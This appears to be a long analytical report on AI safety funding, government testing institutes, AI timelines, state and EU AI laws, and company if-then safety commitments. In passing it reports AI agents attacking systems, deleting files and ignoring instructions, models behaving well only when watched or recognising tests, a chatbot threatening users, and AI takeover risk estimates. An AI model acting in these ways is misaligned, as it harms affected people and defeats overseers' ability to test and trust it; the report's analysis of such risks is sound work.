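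The number of incidents can rise even while safeguards improve. If a company runs ten times as many agents and each misbehaves half as often, it will still have five times as many incidents. To tell whether safety is keeping up, outsiders would need to know how many tests each company runs as well as how many go wrong. But the harm to people whose systems agents enter depends on the number of incidents, not the rate, so safeguards have to improve as fast as use grows just to keep that harm constant.

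Other defences are under strain. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Finding the flaws was good for security in the long run, but the people who maintain websites had to repair the websites faster than they were used to.

### What companies will fix anyway

Companies have commercial reasons to solve many safety problems without public money. Few businesses will pay for an agent that deletes their files or ignores instructions, so a developer that makes its agents more reliable will sell more of them. A serious accident can also bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

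This motive is weakest when the harm falls on people who are not customers. Hugging Face, for example, was attacked by agents whose services it had not bought. Customers also will not reward a company for removing a fault they cannot see, such as a model's tendency to behave well only when it believes it is being watched. A company that spent three months looking for such a fault could lose business to a rival that did not look.

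The companies' own risk ratings offer some reassurance. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document about a model's abilities and dangers, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the company's threshold for helping people create new chemical or biological weapons, but warned that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

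A low rating would not be a good reason to spend less. Anthropic assessed its own product, and a month earlier METR had found that part of one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. The rating also describes one model at one time. And a model may be safe to release because people have paid for safeguards and tests, in which case a low rating doesn't show that the spending is unnecessary.

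### Two testing institutes

Comparing Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is about as close as we can get to an experiment on the effect of government funding. Both test leading models, often the same ones. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one.

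OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. When testers report a weakness before release, the developer can fix it before criminals discover it. This is a clear success for public spending, and it cost tens of millions of pounds a year, which is little for either government.

The two differ in more than money. Transformer says CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Christiano. But in April the White House removed its new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. Officials then gave it only a small part in decisions about export controls on Anthropic's models. By November, AP reported, the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence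 but had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that were never made public. Giving it ten times the money would allow more tests, but they would do little to reduce risk if nobody is allowed to read the results or required to act on them. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has influence because it works closely with other agencies and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

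More money would help CAISI recruit. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs for testing can easily earn more at private companies. He wanted it to attract talented people for limited tours of duty, which he said would take resources. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year including equipment, an illustrative figure, the administration's proposed increase of $17 million would pay for about 40 more, a large expansion for an organization as small as CAISI.

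### Limits on spending more

A field's funding can grow much faster than its supply of trained people. Donors expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while the number of technical safety researchers grew by about 26 percent a year between 2022 and 2025.

A shortage of supervisors is one likely reason. Suppose a quarter of the 600 technical researchers are experienced enough to train others, each takes two newcomers at a time, and training lasts two years. The field would then gain 150 researchers a year, a growth rate of 25 percent. Doubling the newcomers' stipends would not change that rate. Paying experienced researchers to supervise three people instead of two would raise the yearly gain to 225, but leave them less time for their own research. A funder could also hire people who have run research groups in related fields, such as computer security.

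Training programmes are the usual remedy. BlueDot Impact, which has taught people about AI safety since 2022, began making grants to individuals and new projects in 2026, and SERI MATS places newcomers with experienced researchers. The number of graduates who go on to safety jobs is easy to count but is weak evidence of a programme's effect, because applicants talented enough to get in might have found such jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare the later careers of applicants a programme only just accepted with those of applicants it only just rejected. If both groups did equally well, the money spent on training them would have achieved very little.

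Funders are short of staff. Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 70 people working on AI safety, including support staff. It gave away nearly $6 million per person in 2025 and would give away about $14 million per person in 2026. Longview would give away about $27 million for each of its 13 people, and two people at the OpenAI Foundation would handle $250 million. Staff with that much to distribute have little time to examine small projects, so they will probably make larger grants to organisations they already know. Some of those grants will be good, but new approaches may go unfunded even though money is plentiful.

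Computing power is easier to buy than experience. If each of the 600 technical safety researchers used AI agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher ($2,400 worth a day) for 250 working days a year, this would cost $360 million, about two-thirds of what the main donors gave in 2025. So the field could spend much more money without hiring anyone, and more still if automated researchers can do much of the research. But the return might be disappointing, since OpenAI's models have improved only slightly faster than the industry's despite its researchers' heavy use of agents.

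Money also cannot buy access to unreleased models, which requires the companies' cooperation. Cooperation sometimes saves money too. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is putting in, according to HM Treasury. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so accepting the credits creates little conflict of interest. An institute that judges whether those companies' models are safe would find it harder to publish unfavourable findings about a company that donated most of its computing power.

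AISI funds outside researchers as well as doing its own research and tests, and reports more than £15 million in research grants. These grants are a useful alternative for researchers who don't want money from donors or companies, but they are small compared with the hundreds of millions that donors give.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable or easier to sell. The best-known example is training language models on human feedback, a method Christiano helped invent to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. The method also turned language models into helpful assistants, which attracted customers and investment. Developers now use it to make models refuse harmful requests too. It is unclear whether the method has made the world safer overall.

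A side effect of this kind can cancel the benefit of a grant. Suppose the danger is five years away and a donor raises yearly safety spending by 4 percent. Under the illustrative formula for finished work, with λ at 0.5, society finishes about 2 percent more safety work. If the research also brings the danger one month closer, only a seventh of that gain remains. If it brings the danger two months closer, society finishes less safety work than it would have without the grant.

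Few safety grants could speed up AI development much, because the industry already spends $300 billion a year. The risk comes mostly from a small number of discoveries that developers across the industry adopt, and companies might have made some of those soon afterwards anyway. A donor can reduce the risk by asking who would otherwise fund the research. Companies already have a reason to fund work that makes agents better at following customers' instructions, so a grant for it adds little safety and may speed up development. By contrast, better security for the environment where a company tests its agents does not make the agents more capable.

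### Research that goes out of date

Money can also go to research on kinds of AI that differ from what developers build. For more than two decades the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied the theory of ideal agents, and it did much of this work before language models existed. In 2021 alone, two donors gave it almost $20 million. It ended the research programme in 2024 and turned to advocacy. The theory may become useful again if developers build systems that plan more like the agents it describes. So far it has had little influence on how companies control the models people use, and a lack of money was probably not the reason.

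Today's popular research subjects carry a similar risk. In 2025, organisations that specialise in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, had about 120 of the roughly 645 technical staff on the list. Many of their tools work only on the kind of neural network that language models use, so researchers may have to rebuild them if LeCun is right. A donor who expects language models to become dangerous within a few years can accept that risk, because people would need the tools before they went out of date. The same grant is much harder to justify for a donor who expects the danger in the 2040s, when the tools may no longer work on the latest models.

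## Which research, policy and governance to fund when the date is unknown

Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, so funders need a mix of projects that does reasonably well across all the dates they consider possible. A funder who knew it would arrive in 2029 would pay only for projects that could finish by 2028, while one who knew it would arrive in 2045 could pay to train people who are still at school.

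### Why the range should be wide

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argued that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His own 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he has two reasons for making it so wide.

Well-informed people disagree about the date, so anyone who gives a narrow range has to assume that nearly everyone whose estimate falls outside it is wrong. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each should expect to be the mistaken one about half the time.

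Even forecasters known for naming one year tend to give wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord converts these figures into US presidential terms, with a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would therefore have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

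Differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were still far apart, but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier.

Ord's argument doesn't establish exactly how wide a range should be. The faster progress that METR reported at Anthropic is a reason to move the whole distribution earlier, but a few months of evidence from one company can't rule out a long wait.

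He warns policymakers against using uncertainty as an excuse to assume whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them against waiting until the experts agree, because they will probably still disagree when the events begin.

Campaigners who name a single year also risk their credibility, because the public hears a deadline even when a forecaster means a median. Ord expects some people to dismiss warnings about AI if 2027 passes without a transformation, even though *AI 2027* was only an illustrative scenario. In a discussion of the essay, he suggested telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. That statement would still be defensible in 2031 if the transformation hadn't happened by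 then.

### Hedging without betting everything

Ord strongly recommends that governments, universities and charities hedge by giving early arrival more weight than its probability alone warrants, because the world would be least prepared then. He is less sure that people who already work on AI safety should give it still more weight, because they may already have moved from hedging to betting on an early date.

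Ord's example of slow work is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish, and then to have some influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If it arrived that soon, the book would be too late, so the book's expected value is 80 percent of what it would be with no deadline. Ord once thought he had no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but now thinks he took that argument too seriously.

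The discount depends on the reader's timelines. For someone with Kokotajlo's median of 2030, a book started in 2026 would lose more than half its value. Even that loss might not change their decision, because a person's best project is often several times as good as their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it is still the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

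Slow projects can also grow. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But both examples are successes, and a fair estimate of growth would have to include the movements and research fields that never grew.

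A long wait would also change what is worth funding. By 2035 the United States will have held at least two more presidential elections, other companies may have replaced today's leading AI companies after a financial crash, and China may have built its own advanced chip industry in response to export controls. Relationships with today's officials would have lost much of their value by then, though a researcher trained now could still be useful.

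One reader of the essay agreed that timelines should be broad but still thought most people should focus on early dates. The reader expected that work to remain useful if transformative AI arrived later, and work aimed at later dates to be less useful if it arrived early. This seems right for learning how to monitor AI agents, which people will need whenever transformative AI arrives, but wrong for a detailed emergency plan that depends on who runs the White House and which three companies are ahead.

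### How much good an effort does in each scenario

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It considers the leverage of each, meaning how much good a given effort would do if that scenario came true, and sets aside how likely each one is.

In the 2027 scenario, today's leading American companies probably build transformative AI in a world much like the present one. By 2035, governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI, but China may have taken the lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead. In the later scenarios, Forethought expects AI to improve more gradually after automation, so institutions would have more warning.

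The usual argument for concentrating on early arrival is that the danger is greater and fewer people are working on it. Forethought accepts both points but adds that money, skills and understanding can grow during a longer wait. It also counts what happens after people avoid an AI takeover:

leverage = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future if no takeover happens

Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator then uses AI to seize the world. For each scenario, the note's two co-authors therefore guessed the chances of avoiding four other failures, each on the assumption that the previous ones had not happened. In this table, the first figure in each pair is one co-author's estimate and the second is the other's:

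| Chance of success, if AI does not take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No war, pandemic or similar catastrophe ruins the future | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Society avoids serious mistakes in working out its values and bargaining over them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
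| Published product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

The co-authors disagree greatly about how good the future is likely to be, but both value the 2035 scenario most. One rates it 1.29 times as valuable as the 2027 scenario, and the other 1.54 times. An effort would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 29 to 54 percent more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 scenario to do as much good.

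Forethought thinks researchers and policy specialists who already know the field can probably do useful work even if advanced AI arrives soon, because a few capable people could make a large difference. Money is harder to use quickly. If AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027, donors would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before then, since new organisations and researchers need time to become productive. With more time, funders could expand projects gradually and perhaps hire AI researchers in large numbers. To help prevent an AI takeover, Forethought therefore advises people who can start work now to concentrate on early arrival, and funders to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it tentatively recommends planning for 2045, because it thinks humanity is more likely to have avoided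 a takeover if AI arrives late.

The co-authors describe many of these estimates as "illegible guesses" and say they could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario highest if they had made them on a different day. The first co-author's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 shown in the table, so the 2035 scenario is about 1.75 times as valuable as the 2045 one, not 1.93 times. The 2045 values are lower mainly because of China's growing influence. A funder who doesn't share the co-authors' view of China, or who only wants to keep today's citizens alive, would get a different ranking.

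The advice about money may already need revision, because Forethought published it in January 2026, before Chen and colleagues showed that cheap AI agents could do some kinds of safety research. If donors can turn money into research within weeks, they can achieve more in the 2027 scenario than Forethought assumed.

### Multiplying probability by leverage

To set priorities, a funder has to put the probability of each scenario back in. Here is an example with invented numbers, where a leverage of 1 is the good that either a researcher or a sum of money would do in the 2035 scenario:

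| Scenario | Probability | Researcher's leverage | Probability × leverage | Money's leverage | Probability × leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 3 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 2035 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2045 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

Two people with identical timelines can be right to prepare for different dates because their leverage differs. The scenarios rank 2035, 2045, 2027 by probability alone. Accounting for leverage moves 2027 from last place to first for the researcher but doesn't change the order for the donor.

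The researcher's ranking is sensitive to the assumed probabilities and leverage. If the 2027 scenario had a 10 percent chance and the rest of its original probability were moved to 2045, the product for 2027 would fall to 0.30 and 2035 would rank first. With the original probabilities, 2027 ranks first only if leverage is at least 2.5 times as high then as in 2035. On Forethought's estimates of the value of the future, that requires removing 3.2 to 3.9 times as much takeover risk in 2027 as in 2035.

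The products also change as people act on them. Suppose so many researchers prepare for 2027 that the next researcher would have half as much leverage. The product for 2027 then falls to 0.30, and that researcher should prepare for 2035 instead. This is why Ord considers the whole community's mix of work and doesn't tell everybody to prepare for the same year.

If a project helps in more than one scenario, a funder should multiply its leverage in each scenario by that scenario's probability and add the results. A researcher with a leverage of 0.7 in every scenario scores 0.70, which is higher than the 0.60 for a specialist whose work is useful only if AI arrives in 2027, even though the specialist has more than four times the leverage in that scenario. Incident reporting and the security of companies' test environments may be useful in this steady way, since both matter now and would still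 matter in 2045.

### How long laws take

A project can help in a scenario only if it is ready in time. Research lead times range from a few days for an automated experiment to about ten years for a new academic field. Laws usually take effect on known dates, although governments can change those dates.

Even a fairly quick law can take months to come into force. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It was the third state law to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after those of California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and will require developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

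Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that these start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets requirements for auditors' competence and for screening out conflicts of interest. It also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report problems. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day as the main Illinois law.

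The European Union has taken longer. It passed its AI Act in March 2024, but the duties for many high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were not due to apply until August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties to December 2027, and it postponed the duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules to August 2028.

Companies can change their own rules much faster. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, the day it took effect. By 26 May, Anthropic had issued three more versions.

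The last column of this table shows how many times a capability would double in each period if it doubled every four months:

| Measure | Adopted | In effect | Delay | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | February 2026 | February 2026 | none | 0 |
| Illinois reporting duties | July 2026 | January 2027 | 6 months | 1.5 |
| Illinois audits | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months | 4.5 |
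| EU duties for high-risk uses | March 2024 | December 2027 | 45 months | 11 |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products | March 2024 | August 2028 | 53 months | 13 |

These delays don't include the time it took to draft and negotiate each measure. Treaties can take longer because governments have to agree on a text and then ratify it, though governments sometimes move quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

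If the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubled four to five times in the 18 months between Pritzker signing the Illinois law and the first audit, it would grow about 23-fold. For example, it could go from one week to five months.

Legislation can still be useful. The Illinois law requires companies to publish how they will manage catastrophic risks and auditors to check whether they follow those plans. Because these requirements aren't specific to the models of 2026, they will also apply to whatever models exist in 2028. A law that named a particular test score would become outdated much sooner.

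There is also a good chance that the audits will begin before transformative AI arrives. Ord's distribution gives about a 90 percent chance that it is more than three years away, and Kokotajlo's gives a 73 percent chance that AI will not match top experts until after 2028. If transformative AI takes until 2035, the law will have been in force for years. If a legislature waits for more certainty, the audits will still take as long to begin once it acts, and there will be less time left before transformative AI arrives.

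A bigger weakness is that companies write the standards they are audited against. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audits will check whether developers comply with their own frameworks. If a company weakens its framework, an auditor can still truthfully report that it complies.

The dates in a law also give funders deadlines. In January 2028, Illinois will need people who understand both auditing and advanced AI, and there are few of them today. Training them in 2027 would meet that deadline and would still be valuable if AI took another 20 years.

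### Too many researchers?

Some campaigners think the field already knows enough about good rules and should move people from research to persuading governments. A 2025 count of American AI governance staff, based on public websites and LinkedIn, came to the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. The person who made the count ran an advocacy group that most of the field's large donors had declined to fund, so he had an interest in the result.

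He argues that governance research does good mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. A surveyor is useful to a building firm with a thousand carpenters, but a firm with one carpenter and five surveyors would build more houses if some surveyors learned carpentry.

The ratio alone doesn't prove that the field is unbalanced. Suppose its influence depends equally on both groups:

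influence = √(researchers × advocates)

The current split between research and advocacy gives 106. Dividing the same people equally would give 129, about a fifth more. But if research mattered three times as much as advocacy, the best split would be three researchers for every advocate, which is close to the ratio the count found. Anyone who wants to move people from research to advocacy has to show that the rules are already good enough and that persuasion is missing.

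There is some evidence that known safety measures go unused. Buck Shlegeris has said that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the danger, but that companies have little time or appetite for them. He may have meant the danger from AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. Laws still don't require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders, although experts have recommended this for years. SaferAI, an organisation that rates how companies manage risk, gave Anthropic 35 percent in its 2024 ratings, the highest score. A company that combined the best practices of all the rated companies would have scored 59 percent. Persuading Anthropic to adopt its rivals' best practices could therefore add 24 points, but the other 41 would require practices that no company had yet adopted.

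Ryan Greenblatt once estimated that the risk of AI takeover would fall from about 45 percent under roughly today's level of effort to about 7 percent under a strong international agreement that slowed AI down. He has since said that the reduction would be significantly smaller, and one campaigner who relies on his estimates now puts the remaining risk at 19 percent. These estimates are guesses by one well-informed person. They are also weaker evidence for funding advocates over researchers than they seem, because part of the reduction comes from giving technical researchers more time.

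Advocating for the wrong rule can do harm. *Position* (2024), a paper by technical researchers, warns that badly designed registration, disclosure or approval requirements could burden research and favour large companies that can afford to comply, without making AI safe. It calls for research on how to make current regulatory proposals work, and for researchers to cooperate more closely with policymakers.

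That kind of research is very different from papers on the general merits of types of policy, which are mainly what the campaigners have in mind. Illinois would be better able to enforce its law with a study of how an auditor can detect that a model is behaving well only because it recognises a test. Some organisations already take evidence directly to officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined comments on possible federal AI rules and found that groups differed significantly in the amount and type of evidence they supplied. It also found many highly engaged "honest brokers".

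The count is also out of date, because it predates Public First's spending on the 2026 elections. There may still be too few advocates, particularly ones who explain the risks to officials in person, but the 2025 ratio can't show whether there are.

### Should rules wait for evidence?

Governments often regulate AI with little evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

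In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that AI policy should follow scientific understanding. They wanted governments to require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. That year, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and said that rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting that evidence. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A system can also work well until it suddenly fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did after nine successful launches.

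Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they work, for example by making them document risks or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

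They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count, the EU had adopted nine in full by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government AI institute. The state laws have since added several of the others for the developers they cover.

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group of the international safety report. Supporters of evidence-based policy have also called for testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring after release and legal protection for outside researchers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers around the world agree, similarly says that policymakers could greatly help research by setting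 up better reporting from leading developers.

Casper and colleagues call the risk that process rules create some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", but *Position* warns that rules such as registration and disclosure could burden research and keep out competitors. The size of the burden depends largely on who has to comply. A registration form is a trivial expense for a company that spends a billion dollars training a model, but requiring the same form from every university group could waste a lot of researchers' time. Limiting the rules to developers above a high spending threshold removes most of this objection.

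Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's group for not disclosing in their article that five of its 17 members had ties to for-profit companies. They compare demands for more evidence with the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the group's argument is wrong. Many people without such ties also want evidence before governments impose expensive rules.

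Budgets should fund the people who will use the information that companies report. Casper and colleagues want companies to document risks and give regulators the full documents, but this achieves little if nobody at the regulator can understand them. A government that adopts reporting rules while its testing centre is as small as America's CAISI may collect far more evidence than its staff can read.

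### Commitments that wait for a capability

Another way to act before the evidence is complete is to make an "if-then" commitment of the kind Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2023. This suits an unknown date because the commitment's main burdens begin only when AI reaches a specified capability.

Such commitments are now common. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, according to the international safety report. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have also been a foundation for the AI laws of California, New York and the EU. A company can therefore try out a rule before a legislature makes it binding.

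Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it did not have adequate safeguards before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company replaced this pledge with more flexible responses in version 3.0 of its policy. An executive said that promising to stop alone made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and sections on public risk reports and outside review.

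The explanation is reasonable, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But Anthropic could have predicted the pressure from rivals when it made the promise, and a commitment is useful mainly because it holds when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic still showed some restraint after dropping the pledge, delaying training of its next model in November 2026, but outsiders can't rely on that restraint as they could on a pledge.

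It is also getting harder to tell when a model has reached a threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. Even without deception, a company's judgment can change within months, as Anthropic's did on whether AI had doubled the pace of its research.

Safeguards also take time to build, so the trigger for starting work has to be set well below the dangerous level of capability. How far below depends on how fast the capability grows. Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build. If the capability doubles every seven months, it will grow 3.3-fold in that time, and a trigger at 30 percent of the dangerous level would be early enough. If it doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold, so that trigger would be far too late and would have to be set at one-eighth of the dangerous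 level instead.

One way to reduce this problem is to build safeguards before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Better computer security, trained inspectors and tested ways to shut down a group of agents cost much less than halting AI development. A government can delay expensive restrictions until AI has the capability that would justify them, but it has to pay for these preparations in advance.
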